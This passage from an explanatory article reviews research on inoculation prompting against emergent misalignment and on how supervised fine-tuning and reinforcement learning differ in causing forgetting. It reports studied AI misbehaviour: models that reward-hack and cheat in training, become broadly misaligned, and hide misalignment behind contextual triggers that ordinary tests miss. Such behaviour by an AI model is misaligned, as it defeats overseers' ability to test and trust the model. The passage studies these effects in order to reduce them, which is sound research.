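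The proposed reason is that the prompt already makes the behaviour likely, so gradient descent changes the model less. Suppose the probability of a Spanish answer is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = b without the prompt and z = b + c with it. Before training, the probability is 1% without the prompt and 95% with it. Training without the prompt until the probability reaches 99% raises b from −4.6 to 4.6. Training with the prompt to the same level raises z only from 2.9 to 4.6, and b and c share that increase equally, so b rises to about −3.8. After training with the prompt, the model answers in Spanish only about 2% of the time when the prompt is removed.

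The same method reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data for three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. This greatly lowered the rate of emergent misalignment on all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A prompt that described subtle errors in code also worked, but a very similar prompt about writing code, with no mention of errors, did not. The educational control in the original experiment fits this explanation, because the stated reason for the request already accounts for the insecure answer.

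MacDiarmid and others inoculated a model during reinforcement learning by telling it that reward hacking was acceptable in the training tasks. This reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. In *Shallow Beliefs*, inoculated models also scored about as well as models that never learned to cheat, but teaching the same idea through synthetic documents did not protect the model. The model trained on these documents expressed the belief that cheating was compatible with good behaviour, even in adversarial debates, so a belief expressed under questioning is not enough to replace the prompt during training.

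Training can also tie a behaviour to a prompt that doesn't explain it. In the Spanish example, suppose the prompt has no effect at first, so the model starts with a 1% chance of Spanish with or without it. The two weights still share the increase, and training leaves a 50% chance of Spanish without the prompt instead of 99%. Maxime Riché and a co-author argued in February 2026 that this confounds results on inoculation. The code prompt that failed in Tan and colleagues' experiments shows that the instruction's meaning matters too.

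Tan and colleagues found that an inoculated model still occasionally gave misaligned answers under normal conditions, and that some new system prompts brought the misalignment back fairly easily. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so tests that use only ordinary prompts may miss it.

### How far fine-tuning moves a model

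Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the new data do not involve, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different settings and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. They found the same difference in a robot-control model.

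The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, averaged over inputs from the new task:

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log(π₀(y|x)/π(y|x))

In a small experiment on digits, the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while various measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. A small change in weights is therefore weak evidence of a small change in behaviour. In language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues could not explain why a larger divergence on the new task damages old abilities.

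In the digit experiment, the network had to indicate whether a digit was odd or even, and could answer with any digit of the same parity. The researchers could therefore calculate which correct answers were closest to the network's original behaviour. Supervised training on these answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model matched that model. The choice of training answers thus mattered more than the type of algorithm.

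Reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model because it mostly strengthens answers the model already gives. A version that only reinforced correct answers behaved similarly, so penalising wrong answers did not explain the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training reaches the successful policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀). The forgetting measure takes the two models in the opposite order, KL(π₀‖π).

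Ordinary gradient steps may not reach that policy exactly. In the earlier example with three strategies, the two successful ones started at 10% and 5%. The closest successful policy keeps their two-to-one ratio, at 67% and 33%, and has a KL(π‖π₀) of 1.9. Gradient steps instead led to about 95% and 4%, with a divergence of about 2.1. Supervised training on examples of only the second strategy would raise the divergence to 3.0.

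Staying close to the original model does not prevent emergent misalignment if the reward favours bad answers. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect advice or insecure code, and training on many of these subjects made it broadly misaligned. The effect was much stronger in a version without safety training, a difference they had not seen with supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training examples.
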